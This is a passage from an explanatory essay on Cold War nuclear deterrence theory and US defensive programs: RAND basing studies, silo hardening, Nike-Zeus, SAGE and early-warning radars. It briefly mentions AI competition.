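# Defensive Technology in Nuclear Deterrence and Its Lessons for AI Competition

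## What do deterrence, offense and defense mean in nuclear strategy?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack through the prospect of nuclear retaliation. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, deterrence became the main way the United States tried to avoid a nuclear attack on itself and its allies, and it remained so until the Cold War ended. Because a threat to retaliate does not physically stop bombers or shelter people, it differs from defense, but in the 1950s and 1960s the US government also paid for radar lines, interceptor aircraft, underground missile silos and long research into shooting down ballistic missiles. Strategists of those decades developed terms for classifying such measures. Writers on competition in artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed much of this vocabulary, most directly in a proposal that states deter one another from pursuing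 superintelligence by threatening sabotage.

Austin Long's *From Cold War to Long War* (2008), a history of deterrence research at the US think tank RAND, gives the usual definition of deterrence as manipulating an adversary's estimate of what it would gain or lose by an action. It also defines deterrence more bluntly as generating fear. Under both definitions, deterrence depends on what the adversary believes, so a weapon does not deter an adversary that doesn't know about it or doesn't expect anyone to use it.

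### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment prevents an attack by threatening unacceptable harm in return, while deterrence by denial prevents it by making the attack unlikely to succeed. The political scientist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction in a 1959 monograph and wrote at length about how deterrence relates to defense in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on denial strategies, still takes its definitions from him.

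A clear example of deterrence by punishment is the policy that John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's Secretary of State, announced in early 1954. The United States would rely on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly", at places of its own choosing. Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, reads the speech to mean that even a small attack with non-nuclear weapons might bring a devastating nuclear strike on Soviet and Chinese bases, factories and cities. The RAND economist Henry Rowen presented Congress with an alternative based on denial. Rowen (1960), in *National Security and the American Economy in the 1960's*, argued that the NATO countries could afford enough non-nuclear forces to defeat a Soviet invasion of Western Europe on the ground, though he doubted that they would find the political will. A Soviet leader who expected to lose that battle would have had little reason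 to start it, whether or not he expected American nuclear retaliation.

The two kinds of threat differ in how far an opponent is likely to believe them. Alexander George, another political scientist, wrote the aggressor's calculation as an inequality, which Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, uses to compare them. Deterrence is likely to hold when the aggressor believes that

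p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the defender responds, C the cost to the aggressor, R the further damage that the aggressor risks, and B the benefit of a successful attack. Put B at 100. If the defender is 90 percent likely to respond, C and R together need only exceed about 11. If the defender is 10 percent likely to respond, they must exceed 900.

The probability p that a threat will be carried out is usually high for denial and low for punishment. Soldiers under attack will almost certainly shoot back. A president whose own cities are exposed to Soviet bombs may hesitate to order the destruction of Moscow, especially when the victim of the attack is an ally. According to Long's RAND history, once Soviet forces could hit Washington in return, the United States faced the problem of convincing the Soviet Union that an attack on Berlin would bring an American attack on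 Moscow. Punishment makes up for its low probability by the size of the harm. Yamashita notes that the aggressor also finds this harm harder to estimate than the strength of a defending army, which is largely public knowledge.

George's inequality fits denial better than punishment. It assumes that the aggressor benefits only if the defender fails to respond, which is reasonable if the response expels the invader. But a punished aggressor may suffer terribly and still hold the conquered ground. William Kaufmann, a RAND analyst, allowed for this in 1958, writing that the attacker's losses must make the attack not worth the effort even if he achieves his aim. On that reading, the condition is p(C + R) > B, and the figure of 900 in the example becomes 1,000. The difference between the two conditions grows from small when a response is improbable to large when it is nearly certain. Snyder himself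 warned against separating denial from punishment too sharply, and an army that halts an invasion also kills many invaders.

Snyder also distinguished deterrence from defense. Deterrence makes an attack less likely by influencing the enemy's intentions, while defense limits the damage from an attack by reducing the enemy's capability. The same equipment can do both. An anti-aircraft missile, for example, may discourage a raid beforehand and may shoot down a bomber during one.

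### Striking first, striking second

In ordinary language, a first strike is whichever nuclear attack comes first. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, thought this definition too loose. In his San Francisco speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) reserved "first-strike capability" for the power to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces. A salvo of Soviet missiles that destroyed nearly all American bombers on their runways would have been a first strike in his sense only if American missiles and submarines were gone too, since submarines still at sea could retaliate.

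Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Only the weapons in a peacetime arsenal that can survive an attack count toward it. The standard example is the Polaris missile submarine. The United States had 41 of them in 1967, with 656 missile launchers, and McNamara said most were under the sea at all times, where an attacker could not easily find them.

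A counterforce attack targets the enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. According to Njolstad, the earliest American war plans, from 1946 and 1947, called for bombers to strike some twenty Soviet cities in the hope of a quick surrender. After the Soviet nuclear test of 1949, planners gave top priority to a new mission, code-named Bravo, to destroy Soviet forces able to deliver nuclear weapons against Western targets. A separate mission, Delta, targeted the industry that supported the Soviet war effort. Counterforce does not require striking first, since a country that has already been attacked may fire at the bombers and missiles the enemy has held back to weaken the next attack.

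Defense can be active or passive. Active defense destroys attacking bombers or missiles on their way to the target, as when a fighter pilot shoots down a bomber over northern Canada. Passive defense reduces the harm of an attack without stopping it. Examples include a fallout shelter under a school and the underground silo of a Minuteman, an American intercontinental missile of the 1960s.

By the mid-1960s, US planners were measuring their forces against two standards, which combined these elements differently. One of them, assured destruction, meant always being able to destroy the attacker as a society after absorbing its first strike. By McNamara's figures, American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging more than a megaton each (the explosive force of a million tons of TNT). He said that 400 such weapons, if they reached the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third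 of its population and half of its industry. The United States could therefore lose four-fifths of its alert weapons to surprise attack, mechanical failure or Soviet defenses and still meet the standard. The calculation did not include how many Americans would survive.

Damage limitation means reducing one's own losses in a nuclear war by combining counterforce attack, active defense and passive defense. American missiles might destroy some Soviet bombers before takeoff, fighters and anti-aircraft missiles might shoot down some of the rest, and shelters might save part of the population from those that got through. Rowen did not expect a good result. He said several thousand megatons on the United States could kill over half its people, but he thought an expanded program, with luck, might allow much of the population and economy to survive.

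People already disagreed in 1960 about whether to spend money on this. Supporters of what Rowen called minimum deterrence wanted to cut the active defenses of cities, spend nothing on civil defense, and keep only enough offensive weapons to destroy some enemy cities in retaliation. Rowen preferred "deterrence plus insurance". He thought good policy could make nuclear war less likely but doubted that it could eliminate the risk, and he argued that a government that accepted some remaining chance of war ought to prepare for it.

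### From hours to half an hour

Nuclear war in the late 1940s would have begun slowly. According to Njolstad, the standard American atomic bomb of 1948 took a crew of 39 more than two days to assemble, and only a large bomber could carry it. The Soviet threat of the early 1950s also came by aircraft. A jet bomber flying at 500 miles an hour needs ten hours to cover 5,000 miles, roughly the distance between the Soviet and American heartlands, and the propeller-driven bombers of the time were slower. Radar stations far enough north could give hours of warning. That was enough time for American bombers to take off and for fighters to intercept the raid, then try again farther south if the first attempt failed.

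In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM. Its engines burn for only a few minutes. The warhead then coasts through space on a high arc and hits a target 5,000 miles away about half an hour after launch, traveling about twenty times faster than a jet. Commanders could not use all of that half hour, because ground radar cannot detect a missile until it has climbed above the horizon, and they then have to receive the signal and decide what it means. General Thomas Power, the commander of the American bomber force, told a House committee that his alert crews were ready to act on fifteen minutes' warning. In testimony that Rowen quotes, he then asked what they could do with none, since the Soviet Union might have many missiles before the new missile-warning radars were working.

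Rowen also noted that a missile's flight time is predictable, so an attacker can schedule warheads to arrive together at bases thousands of miles apart, which is hard to do with bombers. He added that the warheads were powerful and accurate enough to destroy anything unprotected on an airfield, including the planes and their crews, and that their speed made every active defense then in existence useless. Fighters and anti-aircraft missiles that could deal with a bomber could not catch an ICBM warhead.

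This made deterrence by denial even harder, because nuclear weapons had already raised the standard that a defense must meet. Suppose that defenders shoot down one bomber in ten on every raid. In a long war with ordinary bombs, that is a serious defense, since only about 35 percent of the original bombers are left after ten raids. But if 300 bombers come once, each with a single nuclear bomb, 30 bombs still fall even if the defenders shoot down nine bombers in ten. Long's RAND history concludes that the nuclear revolution made denial unpromising, particularly once there were ICBMs, and that the threat of harm therefore dominated Cold War thinking about deterrence.

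### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is the problem that measures one state takes to make itself safer can make another less safe, because a state that arms itself for safety cannot easily prove that it wants nothing more. The political scientists John Herz, in 1950, and Robert Jervis, in 1976, wrote the standard accounts of it. Suppose country A builds up its forces to deter country B. B's government sees forces that might also be used to attack, and builds up its own. A's government then has more reason for alarm than before, and builds again, although neither government may have wanted a war. Rowen saw this difficulty in American policy, since the United States wanted to look formidable but looking too threatening could be risky. The economist Thomas Schelling stressed that a deterrent threat needs some reassurance to go with it, because an opponent who expects to suffer the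 harm in any case gains nothing by holding back. Theorists tie the severity of the dilemma to the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending with the technology of the time, which they measure in different ways.

### Defending weapons and defending people

Nuclear strategists had to distinguish defending weapons from defending people, though both are called defense in everyday speech. A concrete lid over a missile protects a weapon that a state would use to retaliate, so it preserves that state's power to punish the enemy. A shelter under a school protects people whom the enemy's retaliation would kill, so it reduces the enemy's power to punish.

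Both active and passive measures can contribute to deterrence, and the same weapon can serve either deterrence or defense. Rowen counted the continental air defense system among the forces that helped to deter an attack, mainly because it could warn the bombers of a raid in time. Its fighters and missiles also gave some protection to command posts and to bombers that were not ready to fly. The interceptors added to the warning even if they hit nothing, because a Soviet raid enlarged to overwhelm them would be easier to detect, in preparation or on the way. The same fighters could also defend New York, depending on where the Air Force stationed them and what lay within their range.

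Protecting missiles and protecting cities also differ in how well a defense has to perform. McNamara's measure of a ruined society was 400 one-megaton weapons, a figure that can be applied roughly to either country. If a Soviet attack destroyed half of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos, the remaining 500 would be enough to meet that standard even if a few failed in flight. But if the Soviets fired 1,000 one-megaton warheads at American cities and a defense stopped half of them, the 500 that got through would be enough to ruin the United States.

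## Why did a strategy of retaliation need defensive technology?

A threat to retaliate is only as strong as the forces that would survive a first strike. In the mid-1950s, American retaliatory forces were mainly bombers parked in the open on a few dozen airfields. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force responsible for long-range nuclear attack, kept as many as 65 aircraft on a single base, and one Soviet plane that reached the base could destroy them all.

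RAND came to this problem through a study it began for the Air Force in 1951 on where to base bombers. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared bases by their distance from Soviet targets, from their own supplies, and from the places where an attack on them might start. A base near the Soviet Union saved fuel and tanker aircraft, but Soviet bombers could reach it more easily.

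The next study, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), examined bases in the United States. A team of engineers, physicists, meteorologists and Air Force officers used maps to plan hypothetical Soviet attacks, accounting for the winds along each route. In one attack set in 1956, 148 Soviet bombers flew in at night, at about 1,000 feet, through gaps in the radar cover. The team expected 102 bombs to explode on target and destroy 95 percent of the American aircraft. The bases had about half an hour's warning on average, but most bombers needed many hours to get ready for combat. In another attack, set in 1961, the Soviets used 250 ICBMs. Fewer than half of the missiles worked, but those that did damaged about 70 percent of the bombers and tankers.

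RAND tried not to exaggerate the threat. It assumed that American fighters would be about five times as successful as they had been in a recent exercise, and that Soviet forces would be no larger than intelligence estimates. Those estimates proved too high for missiles, since the Soviet Union had far fewer than 250 ICBMs in 1961. But an attack on unprotected weapons does not need that many. By RAND's calculations, 24 Soviet missiles could destroy about 80 percent of the first 120 American ICBMs if the Air Force left them unsheltered in three clusters.

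RAND therefore thought the United States did not need to match the Soviet Union plane for plane. It instead proposed some fifty measures, including better warning, faster takeoff, shelters and spare airfields. It estimated their cost at about 5 percent of what the United States already planned to spend on SAC and its defense.

The public learned of the argument from Albert Wohlstetter, the base study's lead author. His article *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) attacked the belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs automatically deter each other. It reached general readers in January 1959 and, according to The Defense Post (2024), was an instant sensation.

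Wohlstetter criticized the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that even a country with ten thousand nuclear missiles would be mad to attack a country that had ten old bombers and ten hydrogen bombs. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter supposed that the ten bombers were kept at ten separate places, in shelters so strong that a bomb would destroy a shelter only if its crater reached that far. Even then, he put a bomber's chance of surviving an attack by ten thousand missiles at about one in a million.

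Survival was only one of six hurdles that a retaliatory force had to clear. It had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the enemy's active defenses, and destroy its targets despite shelters and other passive defenses. Small losses at each hurdle compound. In a hypothetical case where a bomber had an 80 percent chance of clearing each of the last five, only about a third of the force would complete its mission.

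Wohlstetter and the people he criticized disagreed mainly about how much risk a Soviet government would run. He cited the diplomat George Kennan, who thought the American concern with surprise attack was obsessive. Wohlstetter answered that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well. A Soviet leader who faced a revolt in Eastern Europe, or who expected an American attack, might also see striking first as the smaller risk. RAND's 1956 study cited Japan as a precedent. Before Pearl Harbor, Japanese planners debated whether their chances were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60, and Japan attacked even though most of them leaned toward the lower figure. These arguments show why American planners did not want to depend on Soviet caution, although they are not evidence that Soviet leaders were considering a surprise attack.

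Wohlstetter compared two countries with unprotected weapons to gunfighters in a Western. Each can survive only by shooting first, so each has a reason to shoot early even if both would prefer to walk away. If both countries can retaliate after absorbing an attack, neither gains by striking early, and both can wait when an alarm might be false.

### Ways to survive a first strike

The Air Force first tried to protect its bombers by basing them farther from the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter estimated that the Soviets could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield on nearby overseas bases as on bases in the United States. In the early 1950s, the Air Force decided to bring many bombers home and use the overseas bases mostly for refueling.

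Dispersal spreads the force over more airfields, so the Soviets would have needed more bombs and a bigger, more visible raid. In 1956 the Air Force planned to go from 29 SAC bases in the United States to 55 by 1962. But the attacker could answer each new base with one more weapon. Wohlstetter put the cost of a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers, at about half a billion dollars over five years, and the cost of a Soviet ICBM that might destroy it at about $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker would destroy roughly ten dollars' worth of bombers for every dollar it spent.

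Keeping crews on alert helps if there is warning. RAND tested a raid by 300 bombers that flew around the end of the northern radar line. When a third of SAC could take off within fifteen minutes, almost all of that third survived. When the same crews needed an hour, at most 15 percent of the whole force got away ready for combat.

An airborne alert removes the need for warning by keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times. Wohlstetter found in congressional testimony that the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4 percent of the time, though many people believed that a third of SAC was always flying. Designers had built these planes for speed and range rather than endurance, so a permanent patrol was expensive and raised the risk of accidents. *Potential Contribution of Nike-Zeus to Defense of the U.S. Population* (1959), a report by the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation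 Group (WSEG), put the cost of keeping a third of the B-52 heavy bombers aloft at $67 million a year for each base. Wohlstetter and Rowen's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959) recommended an airborne alert only as an emergency measure for B-52s.

Hardening means building a shelter or silo strong enough to withstand a nearby explosion. Its value depends on the attacker's accuracy, which engineers measure by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the warheads land. The usual formula for the chance that one warhead destroys a small target is

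P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

where R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the target. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, applied this reasoning to a 500-kiloton bomb with a CEP of three nautical miles, or about 18,200 feet. Against a bomber in the open, the lethal radius was 17,400 feet, which gives the missile nearly an even chance. An underground shelter built to withstand a blast pressure of 55 pounds per square inch cut the radius to 3,600 feet and the chance to less than 3 percent. A shelter that failed only inside the crater or its lip cut the radius to 600 feet and the chance to less than a tenth of 1 percent.

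They then tested a salvo of about 300 missiles against the bases of SAC's medium bombers. Losses accumulated because several missiles fell on each base, and those fired from closer range were more accurate and carried bigger warheads. The salvo destroyed 30 percent of the bombers in the weaker shelters and about 2 percent of those in the stronger ones. A weaker shelter cost about $567,000. Nobody yet knew whether engineers could build the stronger one or what it would cost.

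The same formula applies to missiles in silos. Suppose a country has 1,000 silos and each attacking warhead independently has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, which is the formula's result when the lethal radius equals the CEP. One warhead per silo leaves 500 silos on average, and two per silo leave 250, which is fewer than the 400 weapons in McNamara's measure of assured destruction. If stronger concrete halves the lethal radius, each warhead's chance falls to about 16 percent.

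| Warheads aimed at each silo | Silos left on average | Silos left if hardening halves the lethal radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 841 |
| 2 | 250 | 707 |
| 4 | 63 | 500 |
| 8 | 4 | 250 |

The attacker must now aim eight warheads at each silo instead of two. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker must fire 8,000 missiles instead of 2,000 to destroy the same 750 silos. An attacker that uses up its own missiles faster than it destroys the defender's has little reason to attack.

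An attacker can undo this by halving its CEP, which returns the ratio in the formula to one and again gives each warhead an even chance of destroying its target. A bigger warhead helps much less, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. Offsetting the same hardening that way would take eight times the explosive power. Wohlstetter and Hoffman knew that their method depended on inaccurate missiles, and they warned that it might not suffice against piloted bombers, which could deliver heavier bombs more precisely.

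Polaris submarines could survive even if the attacker's missiles were accurate, because the attacker would not know where to aim. Wohlstetter thought that mobile, hidden launchers like these had a particular advantage in surviving an attack. He worried more about whether they could retaliate afterward. An enemy might jam the long-distance radio signals that carried the order to fire, or destroy the communication centers that sent them. Polaris missiles were also small, which left less room for decoys and other penetration aids that help warheads get past a missile defense. Wohlstetter and Rowen added that an enemy might track a submarine before it fired, or find it after its first launch revealed its position. They wanted to spend much more on protected command posts and communications, since a submarine can't contribute to retaliation if it never receives its orders.

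### The assessment of April 1961

By 1961 the United States had also spent several years trying to detect and shoot down missiles. *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961), an April review by the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, put spending through the 1961 fiscal year at about $2.4 billion, with another $780 million planned for 1962. The United States had spent $1.1 billion on early warning and $931 million on active defense, nearly all of the latter for Nike-Zeus, the Army's interceptor missile. The rest went to tracking satellites and studying missiles in flight.

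The directorate called the prospect of protecting the urban population from a mass Soviet attack "bleak", and said it always had been. It was confident that Nike-Zeus could hit warheads that arrived a few at a time. But the Soviet Union could add decoys and extra warheads for less than the United States would pay for the interceptors to stop them. It could also explode bombs beyond the interceptors' range and kill people who had no shelters with the fallout.

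The directorate nevertheless gave six reasons to continue. The first was that Soviet missiles threatened the country with annihilation, so the United States ought to explore every alternative, including defenses that stopped only part of an attack. Such defenses, it argued, might limit the damage, complicate Soviet planning and force the Soviets to spend money on countermeasures, and new technology might eventually improve them. The point about Soviet spending is hard to reconcile with the bleak verdict, because a countermeasure that costs less than the defense it defeats puts little burden on the attacker.

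Second, warning of a missile attack strengthened deterrence directly. With even fifteen minutes' notice, some bombers could take off, and their commanders could call them back if the alarm proved false. The directorate expected this benefit to shrink as missiles replaced bombers, because nobody can recall a missile.

The third reason, which the directorate called extremely important, was that defense research helped Americans design their own offensive missiles. In space, a balloon weighing about a pound follows the same path as a warhead and can look the same to radar, but it slows down sooner in the atmosphere. A good decoy must therefore look like a warhead on radar and also slow down like one, and doing both is much harder. To test their decoys, American designers had to observe them with the kinds of sensors a defender would use, which the missile defense program supplied on ships and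 islands under the test ranges. The directorate expected the planned Nike-Zeus tests at Kwajalein, in the Pacific, to provide invaluable data for American penetration aids such as decoys.

This work mattered because the Soviet Union might build defenses too. The directorate thought that a system like Nike-Zeus could suit the Soviets better than the Americans, because after a Soviet first strike it would face only the disorganized remnant of the American missile force, which would be far easier to stop than a full attack. It might also work against Polaris missiles. The United States had spent only $38 million on penetration aids through 1961. The directorate complained that the program had started slowly and asked that budget limits not hold it back. Research on stopping Soviet missiles also helped American missiles get past Soviet defenses, the fifth of Wohlstetter's hurdles.

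The fourth, closely related reason was that Americans who had tried to build a missile defense could better judge what the Soviets were able to build. The fifth was prestige. The directorate thought this required a vigorous program to match the Soviet one, however well the defense worked. Sixth, the technology might become useful if circumstances changed. A defense that failed against hundreds of Soviet missiles could still stop a few from a weaker country, or a few that one side had hidden in violation of an arms control agreement.

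Only the first and last of these reasons were mainly about stopping missiles. The second and third were about making retaliation work.

### Silos or interceptors

The directorate also considered using interceptors to protect American missiles rather than cities. It reported studies that found hardening, mobility and redundancy cheaper than deploying Nike-Zeus. Redundancy here means buying more missiles than the mission needs, so that enough survive an attack.

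The 1959 WSEG report compared one Nike-Zeus battery, which cost about $96 million, with the roughly twenty Minuteman sites that the same money would buy. WSEG favored the battery by assuming that it performed as well as its design allowed and that the enemy fired its missiles one at a time. Even so, the enemy needed only 28 missiles for a 90 percent chance of getting through. WSEG calculated that an attacker would need three missiles, each with an 8-megaton warhead and a CEP of one nautical mile, to be 90 percent confident of destroying one silo. Twenty extra silos would therefore absorb 60 missiles, though they would absorb only 20 if one missile were enough to destroy each silo. If the enemy timed its missiles to arrive close together, it needed only 16 to penetrate the battery, so WSEG judged additional missiles the "surer and cheaper" choice.

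This comparison left out a disadvantage of the extra silos. They were the cheaper form of protection, but they were also more likely to aggravate the security dilemma, because each additional Minuteman threatened cities and an interceptor beside a silo did not.

The directorate left open the use of interceptors to defend some military targets. A hardened command post can withstand a nearby explosion, so its defenders can wait to fire until a warhead is within ten to twenty miles. By then the atmosphere has slowed the lighter decoys, and a smaller, cheaper interceptor is enough. Studies estimated that a reasonably good defense would cost $10 million to $50 million over five years for each small site. The estimate depended on whether the Soviets could make light decoys that survived reentry and still looked like warheads, which nobody knew in 1961.

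### Money, rivalry and prestige

Retaliation depended on defensive technology, but that technology did not dominate the budget. Rowen told Congress in 1960 that national security took just under 10 percent of the gross national product. With a national product of about $500 billion, that was nearly $50 billion a year. The $780 million planned for missile defense in 1962 was less than 2 percent of that amount. At Wohlstetter's prices, five squadrons of heavy bombers would cost as much over five years as the United States had spent on missile defense through 1961. In RAND's 1956 estimate, its whole program for protecting SAC came to about 5 percent of planned spending on the bombers and their defense.

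These figures leave out the fighters, anti-aircraft missiles and radars meant to stop bombers, so they don't show how spending was split between offense and defense over the whole period. The categories also overlap. A Polaris submarine counts as an offensive weapon, although much of what the Navy paid for was a place to hide the missiles. On this evidence, protection was essential to the strategy, but bombers and offensive missiles cost far more than missile defense.

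Rivalry between the armed services is another possible explanation for what the United States bought. The Army had Nike-Zeus, the Navy had Polaris, and the Air Force had the bombers, Minuteman and most of the missile warning program. RAND did its base studies under an Air Force contract. Wohlstetter and Rowen noted in 1959 that minimum deterrence, which called for a smaller strategic force, was especially popular in services other than the Air Force. They rejected it and concluded that the Air Force would keep the major role in general war. In February 1959, Air & Space Forces Magazine published an article that borrowed Wohlstetter's title, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. The article used his argument to call for "overwhelming" strength, even though RAND had declined in its 1956 study to say how many bombers the country needed.

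Rivalry among the services explains the choice of weapons better than it explains the worry about vulnerability. RAND told the Air Force, its own sponsor, that a surprise attack could destroy most of the Air Force's bombers. Wohlstetter and Rowen, both RAND analysts, called the Navy's Polaris extremely promising. The research directorate, which answered to the Secretary of Defense rather than to any one service, also favored hardening and mobility over the Army's interceptor.

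The evidence for prestige is better, because officials admitted to it. WSEG wrote that the requirement for a missile defense rested primarily on grounds other than cost and effectiveness, and that its analysis could show how to use Nike-Zeus but not whether to build it. Prestige was also a motive for offensive weapons. Wohlstetter described the Thor and Jupiter missiles, which the United States was sending to Europe, as a visible answer to Soviet rockets that would reassure nervous allies. He doubted that they added much to retaliation, since they would be close to the Soviet Union and, if press reports were right, would lack shelters that could resist a bomb. Prestige helped to justify research on Nike-Zeus but was not enough to get it into production. President Kennedy's first defense budget continued its development but included no money to deploy it.

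## What did the air defense and warning programs of the 1950s achieve?

The United States began building defenses against bombers several years before it had to take missiles seriously. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, about three years sooner than American intelligence expected. Five days later, an American weather plane landed in Alaska with radioactive debris from the test on its filter papers. The Soviet Union also had aircraft that could reach the United States over the Arctic.

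George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who advised the Air Force, visited a radar station that fall. According to Lincoln Laboratory's own history, he was appalled by the equipment left over from the Second World War and the operators' lack of training. From January 1950 he led a committee of scientists on the problem. The committee concluded that a Soviet bomber could cross the polar region at high altitude and then drop below the American radar beams. The bomber would need to fly low for only about a tenth of the trip, so the extra fuel would hardly matter.

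Low flight works because the Earth's surface curves away from a radar beam. A common approximation for the greatest distance, in miles, at which a ground radar can detect an aircraft is

d = √(2h)

where h is the aircraft's altitude in feet. The area that one radar covers grows with the square of that distance, so the number of radars needed to cover a country is inversely proportional to the bomber's altitude.

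| Altitude of the bomber (feet) | Greatest detection distance (miles) | Radars needed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 265 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 35 |
| 500 | 32 | 70 |

The committee therefore wanted many radars close together and a central computer to combine their data as it arrived. When Valley called computer manufacturers about this, they dismissed him as a crackpot. But engineers at MIT were already building a suitable machine, Whirlwind, for a Navy flight simulator, and the Navy was about to stop paying for it. In September 1950 an aircraft flew past a radar outside Boston, a telephone line carried the signal to Whirlwind, and the result appeared on the computer's screen.

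The Air Force then asked MIT to set up an air defense laboratory. MIT's president was reluctant and asked for a study first. The study, Project Charles, endorsed Valley's plan in 1951, and the new Lincoln Laboratory had about 1,800 employees within two years. Noble, in *SAGE System*, writes that President Truman approved the study over the objections of the Air Force, which planned to fight a war by bombing the Soviet Union. The Air Force's chief of staff had signed the request to MIT, so the service can't have been wholly opposed. Still, the services agreed almost universally that atomic offensive forces mattered more than defense, according to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a history written for the Defense Department. The same history dates the decision to build a wholly new warning system to October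 1953, after the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear bomb.

### One bomber through SAGE

Valley's plan grew into the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. Suppose a Soviet bomber approached Maine in 1960. A coastal radar would detect an echo, and equipment at the site would convert it into digital code. A telephone line would carry the code to the nearest direction center, a four-story building with an IBM computer called the AN/FSQ-7. The computer would combine the report with those of neighboring radars and, after several more echoes, calculate the aircraft's course and speed.

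An operator saw the aircraft as a symbol on a screen and selected it with a light gun, a hand-held sensor that registered where on the screen it was pointed. If the track matched a flight plan on file, the operator marked the aircraft as friendly. Otherwise, controllers tried to radio the pilot, and if that failed, they sent up a fighter to look at the aircraft.

Once the operator marked the bomber as hostile, the direction center assigned fighters to it. The computer calculated where the fighters could intercept the bomber and updated their course when the bomber turned. In one early test, the Whirlwind computer sent steering commands directly to the autopilot of a B-26, whose pilot soon sighted the target. The fighter crews reported their results to the direction center, which could order another attempt. Bombers that got past the fighters faced the Air Force's long-range Bomarc missile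 and then the Army's shorter-range Nike missiles near the cities.

Each AN/FSQ-7 weighed 250 tons and had 49,000 vacuum tubes. Because tubes fail often, IBM put two complete machines in each center, and both were down at once for less than four hours a year. When the system was complete in 1963, it had 24 direction centers and hundreds of radars.

SAGE was the Air Force's design, and it covered all of the United States and Canada. The Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories planned instead to defend individual cities with guided missiles (Delaney, 2019, *Early Gaming at Lincoln Laboratory*). The government paid for both. The U.S. Army's *Chronological Histories of Army Surface to Air Missiles* (1958) lists 61 Nike-Ajax battalions defending 24 cities and key installations by June 1957. By February 1958, the Army had also fired 111 of the newer Nike-Hercules missiles in tests and counted 61 percent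 of the firings as successes. At that rate, two missiles fired at the same bomber would have about an 85 percent chance of stopping it if their failures were independent. They might not be, since jamming that made one missile miss could make the other miss too.

### Hours of warning, then minutes

Fighters need early warning to have time to get ready and room to attack more than once. In the summer of 1952, a group of scientists meeting at Lincoln Laboratory proposed a chain of radars across the far north of the continent, which became the Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line. It ran near the 69th parallel, about 1,400 miles north of the western stretch of the U.S.-Canadian border. A jet bomber would take nearly three hours to fly that distance and a propeller-driven bomber nearly five, which fits the group's estimate of three to six hours' warning.

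The line began operating in 1957 with nearly 60 radars between Alaska and Baffin Island. Some of the radars sounded an alarm automatically when an aircraft appeared, so nobody had to watch the screen constantly, and fewer than 20 technicians could run a typical station. Soviet bombers could still fly around the ends, so the Navy sent radar ships and aircraft to patrol the gaps, and the Air Force put radars on steel platforms off the Atlantic coast. A storm destroyed one of these platforms in January 1961, killing all 28 people aboard.

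An ICBM would cross the DEW Line in seconds, far above the altitudes the line's radars covered. The Air Force therefore built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with radars in Greenland, Alaska and England. One detection antenna at Thule, Greenland, was 165 feet high and 400 feet long, according to Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test*. A warhead climbs hundreds of miles into space, so a radar at Thule could detect it from more than 2,000 miles away. Computers then estimated from its path where it would land, which left about fifteen minutes before impact. The Thule radars started work in 1960, and according to Delaney, the whole system began operating in early 1964.

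The Air Force hoped to get more warning time from MIDAS, the Missile Defense Alarm System. Its satellites carried infrared sensors to detect the heat of a missile's exhaust soon after launch, which could roughly double the warning time from BMEWS. MIDAS was harder to make work than BMEWS because each satellite passed over the Soviet Union for only part of its orbit, so constant coverage required many of them, and the early ones were unreliable. Sunlight reflected from clouds could also look like a rocket. A MIDAS satellite detected missile launches from orbit in 1963, but the United States had no lasting system of this kind until it launched the Defense Support Program satellites in the 1970s.

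Fifteen minutes of warning was enough to save many of the bombers, though not a city. Air Force Magazine (1961) reported that a third of SAC's combat-ready force could go to war within fifteen minutes. Under a procedure called positive control, those bombers could take off toward the Soviet Union and would turn back unless they received a further order to attack. A commander could therefore launch them before knowing whether a warning was true.

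A commander could recall bombers after a false alarm, but not missiles. Suppose nine warnings in ten were false. A commander who launched bombers every time would order nine unnecessary flights and risk accidents, while one who launched missiles would probably start a nuclear war on the first false alarm. Missiles in hard silos also depended less on warning, because they could survive many attacks without being launched. Warning remained useful after missiles replaced bombers because it still helped officials reach shelter and prepare their orders.

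In October 1960, soon after the Thule radars started work, they raised a false alarm when the equipment treated echoes from the rising moon as missiles. A radar measures distance by the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent more pulses. If the equipment matches the echo to one of these later pulses, the moon seems much closer than it is. Delaney recalls that the umpires in a missile defense exercise at Lincoln Laboratory in the 1960s used the same effect to trick his team and, after several hours of argument, admitted that the team's first target was the moon.

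### Tests and exercises

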